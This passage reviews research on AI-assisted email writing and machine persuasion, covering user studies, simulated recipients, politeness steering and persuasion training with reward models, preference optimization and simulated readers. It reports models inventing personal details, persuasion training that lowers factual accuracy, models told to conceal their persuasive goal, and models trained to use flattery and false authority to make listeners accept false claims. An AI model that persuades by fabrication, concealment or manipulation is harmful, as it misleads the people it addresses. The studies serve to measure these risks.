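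Further prompts tell the model to divide the draft into functional units, such as the greeting, the justification and the closing, and list the "intents" behind each. An intent is an editable instruction with a type and a value, such as "relationship preservation: high priority". That intent could make the greeting more respectful, keep the justification brief, and add a friendly line at the end. If the user changes an intent, the model rewrites the units it affects.

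Some of these settings change a message's content as well as its tone. For the dinner, the default excuse is an "unavoidable circumstance", and one alternative is a brief "personal emergency". A user who picks the version that sounds best could send the professor a false excuse.

PersonaMail users can save a set of answers under a name such as "Familiar Senior Academic Mentors" and reuse it for similar emails. The system also records users' edits and the reasons for them, and later offers the edits as one-click changes. Yao and colleagues warn that the saved settings reveal whom a user fears or wants to impress, which would help a fraudster who obtained them.

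#### The user study

Yao and colleagues tested PersonaMail on 16 people aged 23 to 32, mostly students or people early in their careers. Each participant chose difficult emails that felt relevant to them, such as turning down a relative's request for money. They first wrote one email using Gemini's chat window and Gmail, then three related emails using PersonaMail, which ran on the same Gemini model.

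Participants rated PersonaMail's first drafts 5.81 out of 7, compared with 4.31 for the ordinary chat's. After revision, the ratings rose to 6.94 and 6.12. Participants considered about 11 factors with PersonaMail but mentioned fewer than three in their own prompts. They also reported less mental effort with PersonaMail, although the first email took slightly longer overall.

| Average time (minutes:seconds) | Gemini and Gmail | PersonaMail, first email | PersonaMail, later emails |
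|---|---|---|---|
| Giving instructions | 6:02 | 10:21 | 4:18 |
| Revising | 9:22 | 7:30 | 4:37 |
| Total | 15:24 | 17:51 | 8:55 |

It is hard to tell whether the saved settings are why participants wrote later emails faster, because participants had already practised on similar emails and nobody wrote a second or third email with the ordinary chat for comparison. PersonaMail's higher ratings may come partly from longer instructions, which averaged 172 words with PersonaMail and 112 without it.

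More importantly, participants rated their own emails, and no recipient read them. The study shows that senders liked the drafts better, but a sender can be wrong about how an email will come across. The study also did not test the cultural setting on recipients from different cultures. That setting could matter a good deal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that politeness varies between cultures and that systems trained mostly on English tend to default to the more direct norms of English speakers.

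### Testing emails on simulated recipients

Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, did measure how recipients responded, although the recipients were simulated. They built HR Simulator, a game in which the player writes emails as a human resources officer. In its five scenarios, the player must:

- refuse a new employee a private office without dampening his enthusiasm
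- reconcile two colleagues who have stopped cooperating on an advertisement
- persuade a remote worker with a new baby to return to the office
- find out why a long-serving engineer is unhappy
- get a dismissed employee to reflect on his mistakes before the company rehires him

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, played the recipients and then judged whether each email had achieved its goal. Across more than 600 emails, human players passed 23.5% of the time. The best models, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, passed 48% and 54% of the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku passed 28% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 22%. GPT-4o also passed only 22% of the time, so the judge was not simply favouring its own writing.

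Messages that a model rewrote from a human draft sometimes did better than those written by either the human or the model alone. In the private-office scenario, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku each passed 40% of the time when writing from scratch and nearly 100% when rewriting a human draft. The strongest models usually gained less from a human draft, though Qwen 3 gained 55 percentage points in the unhappy-engineer scenario.

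#### What a simulated recipient can show

No human recipient read these emails, so the pass rates do not show how an employee would have reacted. Some scenarios also reward thoroughness more than tone. Under the instructions for one of the feuding colleagues, GPT-4o was to agree only if the email covered four listed points or was equally convincing in some other way, and a longer email is more likely to cover all four. When Nguyen and colleagues limited the models to human-like lengths, Kimi K2's pass rate fell to 30% and Qwen 3's to 14%. Both were still above the human rate of 6% in that comparison.

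In the return-to-office scenario, an email passed if the employee agreed in writing, whatever he privately thought. A real employee might agree and then start looking for another job.

The human score probably also understates what people can do when their own job depends on the email. Some players were curt because they were annoyed at failing repeatedly, and others were evidently joking. One player answered the request for a private office with "don't worry about it bro, thats a you problem".

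Nguyen and colleagues repeated the analysis with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast as judges. The strongest models still beat humans overall, and rewriting still improved human drafts. Whether a rewritten human draft beat the model's own email depended on the judge, the scenario and the model. The agreement between judges makes it less likely that the main result is specific to GPT-4o, but the judges are all language models and may share preferences that people lack.

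#### Stronger judges prefer more tact

Where judges disagreed strongly, the stronger ones preferred more tactful emails on average, a pattern Nguyen and colleagues call "emergent tact". They had the judges choose between pairs of emails, ranked the emails by each judge's choices, and looked at the 151 that two judges had ranked far apart. They then had Gemini 3 Flash score the emails from 1 to 7 for tact, which they defined as getting the message across without saying things that could cause trouble later. The emails that stronger judges preferred averaged 4.27, compared with 3.84 for those that weaker judges preferred.

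In the private-office scenario, for example, weaker judges favorably rated emails that reminded the employee of his higher salary. Gemini 3 Flash judged this slightly condescending, and GPT-5.2 warned that it might provoke an argument. Politeness scores did not separate weaker and stronger judges nearly as well, which makes sense because an email can mention someone's salary very politely and still be tactless. Brown and Levinson's formula helps a writer phrase a request, but tact in this study mostly involves deciding what to leave out.

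The pattern appeared in three of the five scenarios and depends on Nguyen and colleagues' own view of tact. Their scoring rules gave any mention of salary the lowest mark, although the player's instructions presented the higher salary as part of the trade-off. Some managers would consider salary a fair point to raise.

Differences in taste may also explain at least part of the rewritten drafts' advantage, because the rewrites came close to what one judge, GPT-4o, preferred. GPT-4o was one of the weaker judges, and its ten favourite emails in the private-office scenario scored between 3.17 and 3.83 for tact. Claude's rewrites of human drafts averaged 3.89, just above that range, while human drafts averaged 3.04 and Claude's own emails 4.28.

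### The pull towards one register

Nguyen and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash score the emails for empathy and formality. The models' emails clustered at the high end of both, while the human emails varied much more. When models rewrote human drafts, they moved them towards that style, and the drafts furthest from it changed the most. For example, one player had told the remote worker that the company was "very rigid" and made no exceptions. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rewrite opened by congratulating him on his newborn son.

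These scores are approximate, since the researchers compared them with human ratings on only four emails. The scenarios also encouraged this style, and one included a request for a "warm, professional email". A request to write to a friend would do less to encourage formality.

Still, other studies show signs of the same pull. A participant in Yao and colleagues' preliminary study complained of always having to replace "I hope this message finds you well". The neutral rewrites that Sourati and colleagues studied also removed some cues to who had written a text. The risk for tailoring is that the emails to the colleague and the director end up more alike than if the sender had written them unaided. The colleague might then find the email oddly stiff.

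Asking for a different style does not always work. Nguyen and colleagues prompted Qwen 3 30B, a fairly small model, to rewrite model-written emails to score 1 out of 7 for both empathy and formality, but the rewrites were not blunt enough. More of them came out as intended when the prompt included blunt emails by human players as examples.

Even with examples, Qwen predicted the blunt human emails less well than its own attempts at bluntness. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and a perplexity of 1 would mean that it could predict every word. Qwen's perplexity on the human emails was 39 without examples and 11 with them, compared with about 2.4 on its own attempts. Larger models may do better, and the prompt's request for a score of 1 out of 7 is an odd way to ask for bluntness. But the result suggests that including an example in the prompt would help a sender who needs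 a forceful complaint.

### Steering the words directly

A prompt affects tone indirectly, and the model may not follow it. A developer with access to the model's calculations can instead change the probability of each word as the model writes. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared these two ways of controlling politeness.

Their method, SWAI, starts with a collection of online requests that people have rated for politeness. For each token, which is a word or part of a word, it calculates how typical the token is of polite requests:

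score = (log-odds in polite requests − log-odds in other requests) / standard error

The log-odds measure how common the token is in each set. Dividing by the standard error keeps rare tokens from getting high scores by chance.

Before choosing each token, a language model gives every candidate a number called a logit, which determines its probability. SWAI takes the 100 most likely candidates and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest politeness scores. This multiplies a favoured token's odds against an unfavoured one by about 4.5. If "could" and "must" were equally likely and only "could" got the increase, the model would choose "could" over "must" about 82% of the time. Because SWAI favours only tokens that were already likely, it should rarely insert a polite word that makes no sense.

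An and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B could write polite, neutral or impolite text as required, with GPT-4o as the judge. Prompting achieved the right level 56.7% of the time and SWAI 77.2%. When the researchers shuffled SWAI's token scores, accuracy on politeness fell by 25 to 36 points, so the improvement depended on favouring the right words. The text also became less natural by one measure, with perplexity rising from 18.6 to 25.9.

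The comparison puts prompting at a disadvantage because An and colleagues used versions of Llama that had not been trained to follow instructions. The chatbots people use for email have had that training, so prompts should work better on them. The judge is another weak point. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* reports that Zhao and Hawkins, in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025), recommend having people check models' politeness labels.

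SWAI also has no information about the recipient, so it favours the same polite words for the colleague as for the director. A developer could perhaps use a larger bonus for heavier requests, but this would work only up to a point. When An and colleagues varied the bonus in a test on reading level, accuracy was highest at 1.5 and fell at 2.0 and above, as the favoured words began to displace ones that fitted the sentence better.

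## How models are trained to be more persuasive

Training for persuasion starts from evidence of which messages worked, so nobody needs to know in advance why they worked. Prompting a model to use a certain tone, or rewarding it for polite words, depends instead on someone's idea of what a good message looks like.

Researchers have mostly tried this with political arguments, where attitude change is easy to measure. Their findings apply only partly to the student's email, because an argument for a tax policy relies on public facts, while the email relies on the student's own word and an existing relationship with Lindqvist.

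### Imitating successful messages

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gets a model to imitate example texts by reducing a number called the loss:

L_SFT = − average over examples of Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in the example text, and π is the probability the model gives that token after the prompt and the earlier tokens. Suppose an example has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 = 2.30. Training adjusts the model to raise these probabilities, which lowers the loss.

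The formula has no term for persuasion, so persuasion affects training only through the choice of examples. The model learns to copy everything about those examples, including features that had no effect on anyone.

Choosing the examples is difficult because people change their minds for reasons other than the text. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, took theirs from conversations in which models tried to change people's political views. They discarded the conversations of six weak models, then predicted each remaining participant's final position from the starting position, the issue, and characteristics such as age and party. If the prediction was 48 out of 100 and the participant finished at 63, the conversation scored 15. The quarter of conversations with the highest scores became the examples, about 9,300 of them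 for training.

A conversation may score 15 because it was unusually good, or because the participant was easy to persuade or answered carelessly the first time. Each conversation involved only one person, so some of the highest scores probably reflect luck.

### Choosing the best of twelve replies

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations. They cut each conversation into partial ones (the first turn, the first two turns, and so on) and fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict from each part how much the participant's opinion would change by the end. They also had it predict other things, such as the participant's next message and ratings of the conversation, which helped keep it from memorizing its training data.

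When a new participant sent a message, the writing model drafted 12 replies. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. This procedure does not change the writing model.

Suppose the model is arguing for net-zero emissions and the participant objects that energy bills are already too high. The reward model might predict these changes, in points, for the 12 drafts:

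4.1, 5.0, 3.2, 6.4, 4.9, 5.6, 3.0, **7.4**, 5.2, 5.7, 4.3, 5.2

The average is 5.0, so sending the eighth draft raises the predicted effect by 2.4 points compared with picking one at random. If the drafts had the same average but all scored between 4.8 and 5.3, the best would add only 0.3 points.

Picking the draft that a reward model scores highest works better when the drafts vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 drafts is on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and doubling the number of drafts raises this only to about 1.9. The real gain will usually be smaller than predicted, because the top-scoring draft may be one that the reward model overestimated.

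### What the training added

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants talked with a model instructed to persuade them to support a policy and not to reveal this goal. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers measured attitude change on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

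The second experiment tested both kinds of training on two open versions of Llama 3.1, one with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and one with 405 billion.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: attitude change (points) | Llama 3.1 405B: attitude change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No persuasion training | 5.93 | 7.64 |
| SFT | 6.72 | 7.81 |
| Reward model | 8.97 | 9.76 |
| SFT and reward model | 9.07 | 9.93 |

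Across both models, the reward model increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant (95% interval: −0.17 to 0.69). With the reward model, the small Llama was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which moved people's views by about 8.6 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems. But the reward model that ranked the small model's drafts was a version of GPT-4o, and training it took tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. A political campaign could probably afford that, though an individual sender could not.

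The reward model helped commercial models much less, adding an average of 0.63 points across GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts are more alike, so the reward model has less to choose between. The developers' own training made a bigger difference. GPT-4o's March 2025 version moved people by 11.76 points, about three more than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. By comparison, the researchers estimated that using ten times as much computation to build a model would add 1.59 points, and tailoring messages to the participant added 0.43.

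In the first experiment, a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, compared with 8.8 for a seven-turn conversation. A month later, the effects were 3.0 and 3.2 points. The follow-up estimates are fairly imprecise, but they suggest that a conversation's advantage over a single message may not last.

### More claims, and more false ones

The prompts in these experiments asked for one of several persuasion strategies. The most effective prompt told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain prompt that only asked the model to be as persuasive as possible. Some strategies that try to connect with the listener did worse than the plain prompt. Deep canvassing, in which the model first draws out the person's views and listens, moved people 1.53 points less, and appealing to the person's moral values moved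 them 0.78 points less. Storytelling did about as well as the plain prompt.

Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more attitude change. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between all experimental conditions, and 75% among the commercial models.

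Information density does not seem to explain most of the reward model's benefit. With the reward model, the two Llama models made 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. The reward model must also have selected for something else, perhaps claims that answered the participant's objection.

#### The loss of accuracy

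The researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate 466,769 claims for accuracy from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, which counted as accurate, but the share was lower where models were most persuasive:

| Comparison | Accurate claims |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025), other prompts | 78% |
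| GPT-4o (March 2025), facts-and-evidence prompt | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, other prompts (second experiment) | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, facts-and-evidence prompt (second experiment) | 56% |

The reward model lowered the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning raised it by 4.9 points but had little effect on persuasion.

The evidence suggests that false claims did not make the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama to make up information, its accuracy fell by a further 2.5 points but it became no more persuasive. Conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. More likely, the models made false claims because they were pushed to produce many claims and ran short of true ones. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims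 per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise.

To estimate what someone could achieve by combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training, the researchers picked the 500 conversations they predicted would be most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who had initially disagreed. The conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims each, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

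An extension request contains few public facts, but similar training could still encourage a model to invent details. If supervisors are more likely to grant requests that mention a temperature of 39.4 degrees, a reward model will favour drafts that mention one, even if the student never took their temperature. Sun and colleagues found that models often invent personal details even without such training. If the student sent such a draft, they would be making a false claim to Lindqvist.

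### Learning from winning and losing texts

Unlike SFT, preference optimization also shows the model texts that worked less well. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, used a version called identity preference optimization (IPO). They built their pairs from a collection of arguments published by Anthropic, which includes readers' agreement with each claim before and after reading. Each pair had two arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed agreement by over two points more than the other. The IPO loss is:

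L_IPO = average over pairs of [log(π(w | x) / π_ref(w | x)) − log(π(l | x) / π_ref(l | x)) − 1/(2τ)]²

The winning text is w and the losing text is l. The reference model, π_ref, is a copy of the model from before this stage of training. Each logarithm therefore measures how much more or less likely the model has become to write that text. The loss is zero when the logarithm for w exceeds the logarithm for l by exactly 1/(2τ), where τ is a setting the developer chooses.

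If τ is 0.5, the target is 1. At the start, neither probability has changed, so the loss is (0 − 0 − 1)² = 1. Suppose training then makes the winning text 1.5 times as likely as before and the losing text 0.75 times as likely. The logarithms of these ratios are 0.41 and −0.29, the gap is about 0.69, and the loss falls to about 0.09. The fixed target stops training from widening the gap indefinitely, which could otherwise make the model write very differently than it did before.

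#### Testing the stages one by one

Dalmiere and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 8B model in three stages: SFT on pages from conspiracy websites, SFT on the persuasive arguments, and IPO on the pairs. They recruited 835 US adults, who each read texts on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation. One group read texts from each stage of the model and another read texts by GPT-4, all tailored to the reader's profile. The control group read one "neutral" sentence per issue, such as "The penny should stay in circulation."

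| Text | Average attitude change |
|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Llama after conspiracy SFT | 0.103 |
| Llama after persuasive SFT | 0.178 |
| Llama after IPO | 0.185 |

These figures are on the study's own rating scale, not in percentage points. Dalmiere and colleagues expressed the size of a difference using Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual scores. Persuasive SFT raised attitude change from 0.103 to 0.178, and the spread was about 0.25, so d = 0.30, a fairly small effect by convention. The gain was larger for readers with low initial agreement (0.146) than for those who already largely agreed (0.019).

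IPO added almost nothing (d = 0.03, not significant). But with about 175 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The reported averages and spreads are compatible with anything from a loss to a gain of about 0.2 standard deviations. IPO also gave the model little new to learn from, since its preference pairs came from the same arguments the model had already imitated.

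The GPT-4 result is harder to believe. It implies that a tailored argument did no better than one bare sentence, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found a clear effect from a single message by GPT-4o. The "neutral" sentences assert a position, so they may have persuaded some readers too. The paper's follow-up analysis also puts GPT-4 ahead of the neutral sentence by 0.127 for a reader with a typical starting attitude, which does not fit the nearly identical averages in the table. Dalmiere and colleagues did not register their analysis plan in advance, which is another reason to wait for a replication.

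### Why SFT worked in one study and not the other

The most important difference is probably what each study compared SFT with. Dalmiere and colleagues' model had been learning to produce web pages from their titles before its persuasive SFT, so it may have learned from SFT how to write a focused argument at all, as well as a persuasive one. Hackenburg and colleagues started with models that could already hold a conversation and had instructions to persuade, so those models had less to learn from SFT.

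The examples also differed. A model can reuse the structure of a good written argument for a new claim. A good conversation depends on what the other person says, so imitating it may help less with someone else. The conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues selected also included some that had succeeded by luck.

Part of the gap may be statistical. Dalmiere and colleagues averaged each reader's attitude change over ten issues, which evens out random variation and reduces the spread of scores. Dividing by a smaller spread gives a larger d, so their 0.30 would probably have been lower for a single issue. Their comparison also involved 339 people, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues' involved more than 19,000, enough to measure even a small effect quite precisely.

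Hackenburg and colleagues' result is the better guide for a developer whose model already writes competent arguments, and it suggests that more examples will add little. SFT may help more if the model writes poor arguments.

The studies also got different results from learning from differences between better and worse texts: the reward model worked and IPO did not. Two differences between the methods may explain this. The reward model learned from the size of each person's attitude change, while an IPO pair records only which text won. The reward model also chose a new reply at every turn based on what the participant had just said, whereas everything IPO learned had to be trained into the model before any reader appeared.

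### Practising on a simulated reader

Collecting reactions from thousands of people is slow and expensive, so a cheaper approach is to have another language model simulate the reader. In reinforcement learning, the writing model produces a message, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to write messages like those that earned high rewards. With a simulated reader, the model can repeat this process thousands of times without involving a person.

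*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) bases its version on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory about what an informed person should reveal to someone making a decision. Suppose a third of a professor's students are strong, and an employer hires anyone who is at least 50% likely to be strong. If the professor recommends only the strong students, a third of the class gets hired. If the professor also recommends half of the others, two thirds of the class gets a recommendation, and the employer hires them all because half of them are strong. The professor places the most students by revealing some information and withholding the rest, even though the employer knows exactly how the professor decides.

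In Cheng and You's training, a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, argued for a claim taken from online debates and similar sources. A Llama 3.1 8B model read the message and chose one of seven positions, from "strongly oppose" (1) to "strongly support" (7). The reward was:

reward = score of the reader's position after the message − score expected beforehand

Moving the reader from 3 to 5 would earn a reward of 2. The reader model stayed fixed while the writing model learned. Although the theory concerns truthful disclosure, this reward does not penalize false statements.

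Cheng and You then tested the trained model on the original reader and on two others. The table shows the average movement on the seven-point scale after three rounds of messages from the model trained with PPO, one of the two training algorithms they tried.

| Reader model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |
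| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The training made the model more persuasive to all three readers, so it had not just learned the quirks of one. But the gain was much smaller than the gain from using a stronger model. DeepSeek-R1, which is much larger, moved the original reader by 1.27 points without this training. With one message instead of three rounds, the trained model moved the original reader by only 0.03 points.

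#### Choosing a psychological strategy

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, trained models to choose among 11 strategies, including flattery, repetition, scarcity and appeals to authority. The models had to get a listener model to accept a false claim, for example that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris rather than Munich.

No persuasion strategy worked best in every case. On facts about real people, GPT-4o resisted a long list of arguments but was more easily swayed by a message written as if by "a recognized scholar". For a false claim about an art society's official language, the long list worked better than the appeal to authority.

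Ju and colleagues therefore had each model try several strategies on the same false fact. They paired messages that had convinced the listener with messages that had failed, and trained the models on these pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), a method closely related to IPO. After training on 3,000 false facts, the models persuaded listeners more often and used a wider range of strategies without being told to.

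A person could not safely use all of these strategies. The student is not a recognized scholar, and it would be a lie to claim otherwise in a message. The reward in this experiment depended only on whether the listener accepted something false, so the training did not discourage dishonest strategies.

#### Why success against a model says little about people

The results depend heavily on which model plays the reader. In Cheng and You's study, the same untrained writer moved Mistral by 1.34 points and Llama by 0.21, a much larger difference than any produced by training. Without knowing which model responds more like a person, we can't tell whether the training would have a large effect on people or almost none.

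A model's change of position can also be shallow. When Ju and colleagues reworded the question that tested whether the listener had accepted a false claim, the persuaders' success rates fell clearly. A person who believed that Roth worked in Paris would say so however the question was worded, so the listener may have been repeating a recent statement rather than changing anything like a belief.

Cheng and You checked their simulated reader by having 45 people review 149 conversations. The reviewers generally found its changes of position reasonable, but nobody tested whether the messages changed the reviewers' own minds. Cheng and You also cite earlier research in which models' ratings of persuasiveness did not match human judgements well.

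Persuasion that transfers from one reader model to another is only limited evidence that it would transfer to people. Language models learn from similar text, and developers train many of them to be agreeable, so they may share weaknesses that people lack. The simulated readers also had to read and respond to every message, whereas a busy professor can stop reading after two lines, remember the last three extension requests, or ask a colleague whether the student was really ill.

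Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model also stood in for a reader, but it learned from real people's recorded reactions, and the researchers then tested its choices on thousands of new people. Even so, its benefit ranged from 2.32 points with the Llama models to nothing detectable with the commercial models in the second experiment. A method that has worked on other models but hasn't been tested on people could have an effect anywhere in that range, or could put people off.

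## Making a writer sound high-status or trustworthy

A rewrite can change status in two ways. It can claim status for the writer, by making them sound formal and confident and cutting hedges, which are softening phrases such as "perhaps" and "I think". Or it can confer status on the reader through respect, gratitude or admiration. Suppose an employee drafts this email to a director:

> Sorry to bother you, but I think the report might need another week.

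A model asked to make the employee sound senior could write:

> The report requires a further week.

A model asked to show the director respect could write:

> Your comments improved the last report a great deal, and I would be grateful for another week to bring this one up to the same standard.

The first rewrite drops the apology and both hedges. It also makes a stronger claim, because the employee only suspected that the report needed more time. The second adds praise, which should be sincere, but doesn't make the employee sound more senior. It is hard to pursue both goals in one sentence. Under Brown and Levinson's formula, a writer should be more cautious with a powerful reader, but the first rewrite removes the caution in the original.

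Studies of status in persuasive text mostly measure how much respect a message expresses for others. They do not show whether hedging less makes a writer seem more important.

### The social dimensions of language

Social dimensions are things that language can convey between people. In 2018 Sebastian Deri and colleagues compiled a list of ten from earlier social science. They also asked hundreds of volunteers for keywords describing their relationships, and all the keywords fitted the list, according to *Multidimensional Tie Strength and Economic Development* (2022). The persuasion studies below use every dimension except romance.

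| Dimension | What the message conveys | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Facts or ideas | "The archive closes at noon on Fridays." |
| Power | Control over what others do | "You can't register without my signature." |
| Status | Appreciation, gratitude or admiration | "Your talk was the best of the day." |
| Trust | Willingness to rely on someone | "I'll go with whatever you decide." |
| Support | Emotional or practical help | "That sounds exhausting. Can I take your seminar?" |
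| Similarity | Shared interests or views | "I had the same reaction to that book." |
| Identity | Membership of the same group | "We historians should stick together." |
| Fun | Laughter and enjoyment | "The cake survived. The table did not." |
| Conflict | Disagreement | "You're wrong about this." |

Trust is ambiguous in the same way as status. Someone who writes "I'll go with whatever you decide" is trusting the reader, but that may not make the writer look trustworthy.

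In *Ten Social Dimensions of Conversations and Relationships*, Choi, Varga and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on text labelled by crowd workers to detect each dimension. The best result was an AUC of 0.98, which means that the classifier scores a text that conveys the dimension higher than one that does not 98% of the time.

To score a whole message, researchers run the classifier on each sentence and keep the highest score, between 0 and 1. The message counts as conveying the dimension if that score reaches a threshold, such as the 85th percentile. Long messages have more chances to reach it, so researchers then weight each message by its length:

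weight = 1 / (1 + z) if z ≥ 0, or 2 − 1 / (1 − z) if z < 0

Here z is how many standard deviations longer or shorter than average the message is. A message of average length counts as 1, one a standard deviation longer counts as 0.5, and one a standard deviation shorter counts as 1.5.

### Telling a model which dimension to use

*The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Breum, Egdal and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether these dimensions make machine-written arguments more convincing. One copy of Llama 2 70B played a climate sceptic, and another tried to convince it with a single argument. The researchers prompted the convincer to use one dimension. For support, they told it to be caring and encouraging. The sceptic then had to say whether it now believed in human-caused climate change. The researchers ran 100 dialogues for each dimension at each of three levels of stubbornness.

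Arguments that conveyed trust or support succeeded with a moderately stubborn sceptic more than half the time. Arguments that conveyed status succeeded about 40% of the time, and those that conveyed knowledge came fourth. When crowd workers chose the more convincing argument from each pair, the same four dimensions ranked highest, but knowledge came first by a wide margin.

People ranked only arguments that had already convinced the model sceptic, and all of these were on one topic. The more successful dimensions also tended to produce longer arguments, so length may explain part of their success. The case for status is the weakest of the four, because earlier Reddit research cited by Breum and colleagues found no benefit from conferring status. The human preference for knowledge is easier to believe, because Hackenburg and colleagues also found that a prompt to concentrate on facts changed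 people's views the most.

### What models do without such instructions

Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, studied which dimensions models use when nobody asks for any. They took posts and replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. A poster can award a "delta" to someone whose reply changed their mind. All the posts and replies date from before 2016, so people wrote them. The researchers kept 13,504 posts on social and political subjects and 7,254 comments by people who had earned deltas.

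GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B each wrote one reply to every post. Each model was given the post and told that it had one chance to change the poster's view. These models are old, and current ones may write differently.

Nearly all the models' replies conveyed trust, often by opening with a phrase such as "I understand your perspective". Trust was the second least common dimension among the human replies that had earned deltas. The models' replies also had higher odds of conveying support (by 554%), status (159%) and power (118%) than these successful human replies. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 20% of the human replies conveyed status, 159% higher odds would mean about 39% of the models' replies did.

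The models offered plenty of reassurance, but they had lower odds of conveying knowledge (by 47%) and similarity (by 39%). These two dimensions most distinguished the human replies that earned deltas, which mark a change of mind, from those that didn't.

Models also conveyed more dimensions per message. Most human replies conveyed one dimension, about 23% conveyed none, and about 2% conveyed four. Every model reply conveyed at least one, and some conveyed six. The human figures may depend heavily on the threshold. If it flags 15% of human messages for each of nine dimensions, and the dimensions are unrelated, about 23% of messages (0.85⁹) would convey none by chance. The comparison between humans and models is more informative because the same threshold applied to both.

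#### The 83% result

Dönmez and Falenska then showed crowd workers 100 posts, each with a successful human reply and a reply by GPT-3.5-turbo. Three people judged each pair. For 83% of the pairs, the majority thought the model's reply was more likely to change the poster's view.

The posters never saw the models' replies, so the crowd workers' choices measure perceived persuasiveness. The human replies had changed the posters' minds, by the posters' own account, but the crowd workers usually did not choose them. They may have been choosing what they liked. Majorities agreed with 92 of the model's replies and 66 of the human ones. In the 42 cases where a majority agreed with only one of the two replies, the majority chose that reply 37 times.

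The experiment also can't show that expressing trust made the difference, because every model reply in the sample conveyed trust, either alone or with knowledge. The workers' preference stayed about the same whether the human reply conveyed trust or knowledge. Fluency or tidy organization could explain the result equally well.

### What makes a profile look trustworthy

Research on online profiles measures more directly whether readers trust the writer. An Airbnb guest may sleep in a stranger's home, and the host's self-description is one of the few things the guest can read beforehand. In *Self-Disclosure and Perceived Trustworthiness of Airbnb Host Profiles*, Ma, Hancock and colleagues (2017) sorted what hosts wrote into topics and examined how trustworthy readers found 1,200 profiles.

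Longer self-descriptions seemed more trustworthy, and the mix of topics also mattered. Perceived trustworthiness predicted which host people chose, especially among shorter profiles, which differed more from one another. The finding about length has some support in *How Linguistic Features of Seller Profiles in the Sharing Economy Predict Trustworthiness*, where 189 buyers on a Dutch platform rated 259 profiles and found the longer ones more trustworthy.

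A language model can easily write a longer profile that covers the right topics. It is less certain that this makes the host seem more trustworthy, because these studies compared profiles written by different hosts. Hosts who write more may also have more to say or take more care, and readers may be responding to those differences.

A model given little information is also likely to invent details, as Sun and colleagues found with dating profiles. A host who types "teacher, two cats, likes hiking" could get a charming paragraph about invented weekends in the mountains. Many hosts meet their guests in person, so guests would discover some of the inventions.

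If most hosts used a model, profiles would probably become longer and more alike. Guests would then have less reason to choose by profile and might rely more on reviews.

### Job applications when good letters are cheap

The two Freelancer.com studies described earlier found that employers valued tailored proposals much less after language models spread. They also show which kinds of good writing employers valued before then.

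Galdin and Silbert had a model grade proposals on nine criteria. Five concerned the particular job, such as whether the worker had understood the task. The other four were more general and included clear English and a professional tone. Before language models, employers would pay more for workers who did well on the five job-specific criteria, but the general criteria made no statistically significant difference to what they would pay. A professional tone is the easiest thing for a rewriting tool to supply, and employers seem to have valued it little even when workers had to produce it themselves.

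After language models spread, the value of scoring one standard deviation higher on a proposal fell from about $26 to $15. Among proposals written with the site's AI tool, those with higher scores tended to have had less time spent on the application, so an employer who took a good proposal as a sign of effort would have been misled.

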